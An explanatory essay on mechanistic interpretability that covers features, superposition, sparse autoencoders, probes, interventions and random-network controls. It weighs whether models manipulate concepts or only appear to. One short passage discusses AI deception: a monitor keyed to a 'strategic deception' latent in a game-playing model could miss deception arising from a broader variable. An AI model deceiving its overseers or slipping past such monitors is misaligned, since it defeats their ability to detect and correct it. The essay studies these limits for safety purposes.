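# Whether interpretability findings show language models manipulating concepts or only behaving as if they did

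## What is found inside language models and the two readings of it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain such networks by examining the numbers they compute on the way to an answer. Researchers have found many patterns in those numbers that correspond to things people have words for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Texas or a rhyme. They have also found that changing one of these patterns changes what the model writes, often as one would expect from the word.

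Researchers disagree about what this shows. One reading is that the model represents Texas and works out its answer by operating on that representation. Another is that part of the model's computation happens to correlate with Texas, and people describe that part in terms of concepts because the description predicts well. Both camps mostly accept the same experiments, so it helps to know first what the experimenters measure and what they change.

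### From text to a prediction

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is roughly ten tokens. For each token, the model has a learned list of numbers called an embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps updating at that position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

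Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of layers with two parts each. (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 layers.) The attention part moves information between positions, and it is the only route by which the vector at the word "is" can come to depend on the word "Dallas". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

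h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′ is its value halfway through the layer. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus all the updates so far. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one position, such as the residual stream after layer 20 at the word "is".

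After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The whole computation, from tokens to probabilities, is called a forward pass. Given the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, continues with "Austin". To produce longer text, the software appends the chosen token and runs the model again.

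Elhage and colleagues point out that a language model with all its layers removed can at best guess the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". So whatever gets a real model from "Dallas" to "Austin" at the word "is" must happen in the updates that the layers add.

### Features as directions

Looking for Texas in a single entry of an activation, or neuron, mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect single entries to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically although every entry is different.

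So researchers look for directions instead. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction d in that space is a vector of length 1. The dot product d·h, or projection of h on d, measures how far the activation h extends along d. A feature is a direction (or sometimes a more complicated structure) in activation space whose strength varies with some property. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, where each weight is the strength of that feature for the given text. Barez and colleagues regard this as an approximation that holds in some settings, because there are well-documented cases of structure that no single direction captures.

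The best-known example is a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the feature was active on the bridge's name, on paraphrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and on pictures. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was mentioned or shown, which counts against it being a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

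The word "feature" causes confusion because people use it for different things. Barez and colleagues assume part of the conclusion in their definition, which requires a feature to predict the presence or expression of a concept and to be causally relevant to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of the activation space a feature and leave it to further evidence whether it means anything. A third usage applies the word to the property in the text. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes the resulting ambiguity between a vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what the state represents. Someone who reports "a Texas feature" has found a direction, which is a candidate vehicle. Texas would be its content if it has one, but the phrase suggests that this has already been established.

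### Superposition

A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a model had to give each feature its own perpendicular direction, a residual stream of 4,000 numbers could hold only 4,000 features, which seems far too few for everything a language model can write about. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions.

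The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Place their directions at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so that they are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. Now let some of the features be active at strength 1, add up their directions, and project the sum back on each direction:

| Active features | Projection on direction 1 | Projection on direction 2 | Projection on direction 3 |
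|---|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, it shows up at full strength, and the overlap produces only negative values elsewhere. A layer can remove these with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When two features are active, each shows up at half strength. A later layer that uses only the projection on direction 1 then gets 0.5, the same value it would get if feature 1 were active alone at half strength. When all three are active, the directions cancel and their sum is zero.

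The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. If three features are each active independently one time in a hundred, two or more are active together in about 1% of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, this rises to 57%. Text seems to suit the scheme, because few passages concern Texas and few of those also concern the Golden Gate Bridge.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress synthetic data with known features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were often active kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active and equally important, the network kept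 all five and arranged them as a regular pentagon. For three equally important and rare features, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle of the example above. A purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions, because without a nonlinear step like the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature.

Superposition is known to occur in these toy networks because the experimenters put the features in, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several unrelated meanings, which are often cited as evidence of superposition, can also arise when there are no more features than neurons.

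### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

If a real model does store its features in overlapping directions, one has to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

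f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are weight matrices and the b's are constant offsets. The list f is longer than x, often many times longer. Each of its entries is a latent, and each latent comes with a direction, namely the corresponding column of W_dec. Together the columns form a dictionary, and the decoder's output is a weighted sum of dictionary entries. Training minimises the loss

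L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the strengths in f multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild activations well without disentangling them. If α is too high, the SAE discards information that the activation contained. Researchers who use the penalty assume that superposition works as in the toy case, with few features active at a time.

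Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. The loss contains no term for Texas or any other subject. It also doesn't measure how the model later uses the activation, which is one reason people doubt that latents are always features of the model.

A newly trained latent has only an index number. To label it, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, or have another language model do so. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) quotes machine-written labels such as "instances of the word 'the'", "terms related to histopathological staining and tissue preparation for analysis", and the vaguer "references to fundamental concepts and basic knowledge". A good label lets researchers predict when the latent will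 be active on new text, but as Joshi and colleagues note, that does not confirm anything about the latent's causal role in the model.

The Texas features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A transcoder imitates what the model's MLPs compute, whereas an SAE rebuilds an activation. Both use a few active entries from a large dictionary, which in this transcoder has 30 million entries. The researchers examined the text on which each entry was active and grouped entries with related meanings by hand, so "Texas" in their diagrams stands for a cluster of entries.

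### Probes and interventions

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. For example, a researcher collects activations from passages that are about Texas and passages that are not, and trains a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the entries with a threshold, to tell them apart. If the classifier succeeds on passages it has not seen, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, though the model may not use it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a probe that predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request. Such a probe shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer represents or computes it.

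To find out what depends on an activation, researchers have to change it partway through a forward pass and let the rest of the computation run. This is called an intervention, and there are three common kinds.

Adding means increasing an activation along a direction, so that x becomes x + c·d for some chosen c. Researchers at Anthropic did this to Claude 3 Sonnet by holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. Before the change, the model said it had no physical form when asked about it. Beckmann and Queloz recount that afterwards it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and its towers.

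One way to remove a direction d from an activation x is to subtract the projection of x onto d, which leaves x − (d·x)d, with no component along d. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention, setting features to a negative multiple of their original value. When they did this to the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and the model named the capitals of other states.

Swapping means replacing one component with another. In the same study, the experimenters ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which California features became active. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

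Any of these interventions supports the claim that changing a particular component causes the model's output to change on the prompts tested. It leaves open whether the model also reaches the answer by another route. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues report that a more direct shortcut operates alongside the route through Texas.

### The two readings

Suppose a model has a direction that is active whenever Texas is relevant. It is active when the text names the state, describes it, or asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas without naming Texas. Removing the direction stops the model from answering "Austin", and replacing it with the corresponding direction for California makes the model answer "Sacramento".

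On the realist reading, activity along this direction represents Texas, and the model gets to "Austin" by combining that representation with another for being the capital of something. A literal account of what the model does would be incomplete without Texas. Beckmann and Queloz lean towards this reading. They argue that features are functionally analogous to human concepts because a feature brings many different descriptions of one thing under a single internal state, which the model then uses. Yetman defends the more limited claim that representations drive some of what language models do, and treats it as a separate question whether they amount to concepts, or whether they are about the world or only about text.

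On the as-if reading, the direction only tracks Texas. "Texas" is a convenient word for the conditions under which the direction is active and the effects it has. The model adds and multiplies vectors, and none of them stands for a place. Beckmann and Queloz give the sceptic's argument that any system that predicts text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so we should expect to find one that correlates with Texas whether or not it is about Texas. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) puts forward an especially strong version of the as-if reading, on which the significance of even a very sophisticated internal model of the world "depends entirely on human interpretation and uptake".

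The as-if reading is easily confused with the cruder view that language models only match word sequences against remembered statistics. The cruder view includes a prediction about the mechanism, and the experiments bear directly on that prediction. A defender of the as-if reading can accept that the mechanism is intricate, that it generalises and that the Texas direction is a working part of it. Showing that a model is not a look-up table therefore does not refute the as-if reading.

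Both readings accept the measurements of when the direction is active, how well a dictionary rebuilds the activations, and what the model outputs after each intervention. Both can also accept that the word "Texas" helps to predict the results. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and they did not take a side. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that attributing beliefs to language models helps to predict what they do, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

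The two readings differ, for example, on whether a model's state can be wrong. Suppose the Texas direction is active on a passage that is plainly about Oklahoma. On the realist reading, this may be a misrepresentation, because the state stands for Texas and the passage is not about Texas. On the as-if reading, the state has nothing to be wrong about, and the researcher's label was a little too narrow. Which description is right depends on what it takes for a state to represent something. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that engineers use "representation" for almost any internal encoding, whereas philosophers usually require that the state also play the right kind of role in the system.

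The choice between the two readings affects what we can say about a model in ordinary terms, including where its sentences get their meaning. If the model writes that Austin is the capital of Texas, a realist can point to an internal state that might connect the word "Austin" to the city. On the as-if reading, there is no such state to point to, and the sentence may get its meaning entirely from the people who read and write English.

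Evidence of planning can also be read in two ways. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet and found that features for the word "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing those features changed the ending. One can say that the model had chosen its rhyme and was writing towards it, or that an early state raised the probability of a later word and "plan" is a good name for such states.

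The question matters more for knowledge and belief, because some tests for dishonesty presuppose them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* points out that MASK, an evaluation of lying, counts a statement as a lie relative to what the model believes. The test therefore needs something in the model or its behaviour to count as a belief. Even the realist reading of features does not by itself show that a model has beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts from propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something be so. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, a system that represents a war might believe that the war has broken out or have it as a goal.

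## Whether features belong to the model or to the method that finds them

We need to know whether the dictionary entries labelled "Texas" are part of the model, or only part of a dictionary that describes its activations well, before we can ask whether they stand for Texas. The realist reading requires the entries, or something close to them, to be in the model, because a model cannot represent Texas with a state it does not have. The as-if reading only requires them to be a convenient way of describing the model.

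### Compression, labels and computation

People who say that a sparse autoencoder works may mean that it reconstructs activations accurately from a few active latents, that its latents match human concepts well enough for people to label them, or that its latents are the quantities the model itself computes with. Training rewards only the first, so researchers can only hope that it also tends to produce the other two.

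Accurate, sparse reconstruction can be trivial. A dictionary that just lists every activation in the dataset, one per entry, rebuilds each activation perfectly with a single active latent.

Accurate labels don't show that features belong to the model either, as a thought experiment from an online forum illustrates. Imagine a model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the request and set fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers work out the shapes using only those numbers. A researcher trains an SAE on activations from the second half, using requests for many animals. The SAE may well have a latent that is active exactly when the model is drawing a giraffe, another for elephants and, if the dictionary is larger, one for fat giraffes. The labels would be correct, but no later layer uses a variable for giraffes. If someone set the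 fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw one even if its training data contained no unicorns, and a list of animal latents wouldn't reveal this ability.

Steering would not expose the mistake, because adding the giraffe latent's direction to an activation would push all fifty numbers towards their giraffe values, and the model would draw a giraffe.

A plausible reply is that language models differ from the drawing model because they do a huge number of different things, but only one or a few at a time. A model has too few dimensions to give separate ones to the variables for drawing animals, parsing Latin and completing code, so storing them in superposition is useful. An SAE also has a limited dictionary, and may do better by using fifty latents for furriness and the like than a thousand for individual animals. If so, the result depends on the size of the dictionary and the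 mix of texts, both of which the researcher chooses.

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...* argues that features should be recognisable from the model's weights, without access to the full dataset. For example, if a model's training text excluded Wikipedia, an SAE trained on its activations for Wikipedia articles would probably still find a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, although training gave the model no reason to reserve a direction for it. The post proposes mixing five real SAE latents with five made-up directions that have similar properties, then testing whether anyone can tell them apart without the dataset. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner provide some preliminary evidence that the weights matter. They report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer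 the model's behaviour.

The distinction matters for monitoring. In another of the post's examples, an SAE trained on a model playing the board game Risk learns a latent for "strategic deception", but the model uses a more general variable for power dynamics. A monitor based on the deception latent would miss deception that arises from the more general variable in other settings.

### SAEs trained on random networks

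If latents are features that the model has learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should look much worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each model and of copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some copies kept the trained embeddings and others had random ones. They also trained SAEs on the models with their weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of every embedding, so the word "Texas" had a different vector each time it occurred.

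To score the latents, they sampled 100 from each SAE and had the open language model Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge from the label whether the latent was active on those tokens. For the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest model, random networks scored lower than trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

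It may seem strange that a random network has interpretable latents at all. Part of the explanation could be that the structure is already in the text, and random layers pass it on. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few feature directions, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of strengths, mostly zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

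Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The strengths in z are unchanged, so they are just as sparse as before. The directions change from the columns of D to those of WD, and an SAE can learn the new ones as easily as the old. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random layers with a nonlinear step make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

What a random network passes on most easily is which token it received. A latent with the label "instances of the word 'the'" can therefore get an excellent score without the model having learned anything. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

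H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token i. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A latent that is active only on "Texas" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, whereas in random ones it was generally lower and did not rise. This is the best reply to the random-network result, because it is a difference of the kind one would expect if training builds abstract features. It is only a rough measure of abstractness, though. Entropy was also high in the noise control, where the latents meant nothing.

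So a high average label score is weak evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. The evidence for particular latents can be much stronger. For example, layers with random weights seem unlikely to bring together the varied texts and pictures that activated the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### SAEs with random parts

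Researchers can also leave the language model unchanged and randomize the dictionary instead. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the same numbers they had used to build the data, 3,200 latents with about 20 active at a time.

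When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. (Always guessing the average activation would explain 0%, and perfect reconstruction 100%.) Yet three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. It recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier setting where all features were equally common. So better dictionaries are possible, at least for data that fit the assumptions, but explained variance could not be used to identify them. The result also raises questions about famous examples such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the bridge is a rare subject and these SAEs mostly missed rare features.

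Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so for real activations Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that were restricted in what they could learn. They worked mainly on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and each SAE had 73,728 latents. In one restricted version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which texts activated a latent. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change, but each had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

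The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as the ordinary ones on two measures. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAEs, and a language model using their labels was 88% accurate at predicting when latents would be active, compared with 90%. They did equally well or better on a test of targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still has Parisians speaking French. The fully frozen SAEs did worse on most measures. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. But the version with random decoder directions could match the ordinary SAE's 70% accuracy at recognising a subject, such as a profession or a programming language, from a single latent.

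Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a new direction learned in training. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder is also fully trained, and it determines when a latent is active, which is all that a label describes. The version with a random encoder is therefore the more informative comparison for labels, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The ordinary SAE averaged 0.90, so training the encoder clearly affects the scores.

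Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. They did not test transcoders, the type of dictionary that produced the Texas features, so we don't know how transcoders would compare with random versions of themselves.

### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for that number, so some came out positive by chance.

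*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same kind of problem, and that a finding about a trained network should have to beat the same analysis of suitable random networks. The proposed test is simple. Apply the method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, and compute

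p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Instead of randomising the whole model, a researcher can randomise a single block, rotate the activations or use a partly trained model. Each choice rules out a different explanation.

The paper applies its test to three sets of probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The third set predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did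 slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. So this model's trained layers add some information about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

These controls can show that training contributed to a result, but not that the model uses the latent or direction. The giraffe latent might well pass them, because training produced the fifty drawing variables, and without those variables the activations would not cluster by animal in the way the SAE detects.

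*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats what statisticians call non-identifiability as the deeper difficulty. Several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help distinguish between them. The paper takes the pragmatic view that explanations are useful models, but a realist can also accept its argument. Someone who thinks there is one true account of what the network computes still needs evidence that singles out that account. Probes and SAEs only observe activations, so they are poorly suited to providing it. Interventions can do better, but they also have problems when a network has several routes to the same answer.

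### One model, several dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which the dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were highly sensitive to the SAEs' settings and random starting values. Paulo and Belrose report a similar finding in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If two training runs on the same model produce different dictionaries, at least one dictionary contains latents that are not the model's own units, unless the model somehow has both sets.

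Changing the size of the dictionary causes a similar problem. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three variables for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with six latents can match these variables, but one with nine may instead have a latent for each combination, such as "red triangle" or "blue circle". The larger dictionary represents each coloured shape with one active latent instead of two, so a penalty on activity may well favour it, even though it obscures that the model treats colour and shape separately.

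But some of the instability may be harmless. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts whose values form a curve or surface (a manifold) in activation space. In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and years, temperatures and colours also form smooth shapes. Moving an activation along such a shape, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, gradually changes the probabilities of the model's answers.

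A simplified version shows why a circle gives different dictionaries. Put the seven days at equal distances around a circle in a plane, starting with Monday on the right. One dictionary has an entry pointing at each day. Another has only four entries, pointing right, up, left and down. Both rebuild every day exactly, up to rounding:

| Day | Seven-entry dictionary | Four-entry dictionary |
|---|---|---|
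| Monday | 1 × Monday | 1 × right |
| Tuesday | 1 × Tuesday | 0.62 × right + 0.78 × up |
| Wednesday | 1 × Wednesday | 0.22 × left + 0.97 × up |
| Thursday | 1 × Thursday | 0.90 × left + 0.43 × up |
| Friday | 1 × Friday | 0.90 × left + 0.43 × down |
| Saturday | 1 × Saturday | 0.22 × left + 0.97 × down |
| Sunday | 1 × Sunday | 0.62 × right + 0.78 × down |

Rotating the four entries together by any angle gives another dictionary that works just as well. The SAE's loss favors the seven-entry dictionary because it has a lower sparsity penalty. Its strengths always add up to 1, while those of the four-entry one usually add up to more. The model itself might get from Wednesday to Friday by turning two sevenths of the way round the circle. It would then be computing with the position on the circle, which isn't an entry in either dictionary.

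Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None captured these shapes with a small, fixed group of latents. The SAEs spread each shape over many partly redundant latents, most of them active in one region. In the shape representing calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade. On this account, SAEs from two training runs can divide the same shape differently and both describe it accurately. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some of the shapes by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. The groups included ones for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

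This preserves much of the realist's position but changes what the realist should claim. A "Wednesday" latent may not be a unit of the model, and the whole circle it belongs to is a better candidate. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that grouping latents is an unreliable way to find such shapes, and regard it as a workaround until someone builds a tool that looks for them directly.

Adding adjectives to a noun also changes which dictionary latents are active on it. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and recorded the latents active on the noun itself before and after. Typically 20–60% of the original latents switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. This is surprising because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the phrase "yellow shovel" to keep the latents for "shovel"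 active and add some for "yellow".

The loss of latents could be a fault of the SAE or a fact about the model. A general latent might give way to a more specific one, which is a known defect of SAEs, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce that defect, showed the same pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have already used that information and no longer needed it. The model's own activation at "shovel" also changes when "yellow" comes before it, because attention brings in information about the adjective. There is no guarantee that the model keeps a stable list of properties there.

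Bolik and colleagues also compared sets of latents with human concepts more directly. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, so if latents correspond to human concepts, the latents active for "robin" should overlap more with those for "bird" than the latents for "penguin" do. Across most categories, overlap was essentially uncorrelated with human judgments of typicality. The raw activations did no better on typicality, and they recovered the boundaries between categories at least as well as the latents did. So even where individual latents have good labels, the sets they occur in don't behave much like human concepts.

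### The strong feature hypothesis

These results count most against an ambitious, often unstated view that Lewis Smith, one of the critics Bolik and colleagues cite, calls the strong feature hypothesis. On this view, everything a network computes with is a direction in activation space, and each direction stands for something that people can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue of features would then completely describe the model. Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, for which there is considerable evidence, but doubts the rest.

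One of Smith's objections is that there may be no fixed stock of simple concepts for the directions to represent. Even with a concept as apparently simple as "dog", it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or a combination of "dog" with something else. Different ways of dividing up the world suit different purposes, and there is no reason to expect a network to divide it as we do.

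Another objection is that useful variables need not correspond to anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter means nothing outside the program. If a language model had such a variable, researchers who label latents by looking at the texts that activate them could easily dismiss it as uninterpretable. To interpret it, they would have to know what the rest of the model does with it.

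Smith also argues that a system can know how to do something without containing a state that represents what it knows. For example, a chess program may rank one move above another because it searched hundreds of moves ahead. The ranking is explicit, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Similarly, finding a latent for Arabic text shows the form in which the model stores the result of recognising Arabic, but very little about how it recognises it. A simple check for Arabic letters and a sophisticated sensitivity to grammar could both lead to the same latent.

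None of this counts against the claim that a particular model has a feature for Texas. A realist can hold that only some of what a model does involves operating on representations. But the realist can no longer infer from a long list of successful examples that the whole model works that way. This matters for safety because a plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous requires the strong hypothesis, whereas finding one worrying feature does not.

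### Translating activations into sentences

A newer kind of tool avoids dictionaries altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that Anthropic trains together. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h from the model under study and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

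‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The idea is the same as in an SAE, but a few paragraphs of English take the place of the list of latents.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to what the activation encodes, so the pair could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly through how they start the training. Both models begin as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The pair explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this initial stage and 60–80% after full training.

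The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it can draw its own conclusions from an activation. A linear probe can do little more than take a weighted sum, so anything it finds must have been represented almost explicitly. Suppose an activation encodes only that the text is a comic verse, that it mentions a carrot and that the last line ended in "grab it". The verbaliser could infer that "rabbit" would make a good rhyme and write that the model is planning to use it. The reconstructor might not penalise this, because it too can infer carrots and comic verse from "rabbit". The verbaliser would then have supplied a concept that the model had not yet represented.

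The tool is known to add details that are not in the text. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions tend to be right about the theme even when they are wrong about the details, and that claims which recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Readers can easily catch mistakes about the text by checking it, but they cannot use it to check a claim about what the model is planning or suspects.

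For that reason they checked their case studies in other ways. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were garbled. The activation at that position can therefore influence the rhyme, but a change that strong could also create a plan where there was none.

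A different case study gives better evidence. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The faulty data existed independently of the verbaliser, but the verbaliser could still have been wrong about the model's state while being useful as a source of hypotheses, which is roughly how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes further and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

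One way to check a method's findings is to see whether other methods agree. Lindsey and colleagues had already found signs of the rabbit rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder, which contains no language model that could guess the rhyme. It is unlikely that the transcoder and the natural language autoencoder both found the rabbit by accident. But the strength of such evidence depends on how independent the methods are. SAEs, transcoders and natural language autoencoders are all trained on some form of reconstruction, and in each case a language model or a person supplies the words. If features from two SAEs are both labeled "giraffe", that is only weak evidence that the drawing model has a variable for giraffes.

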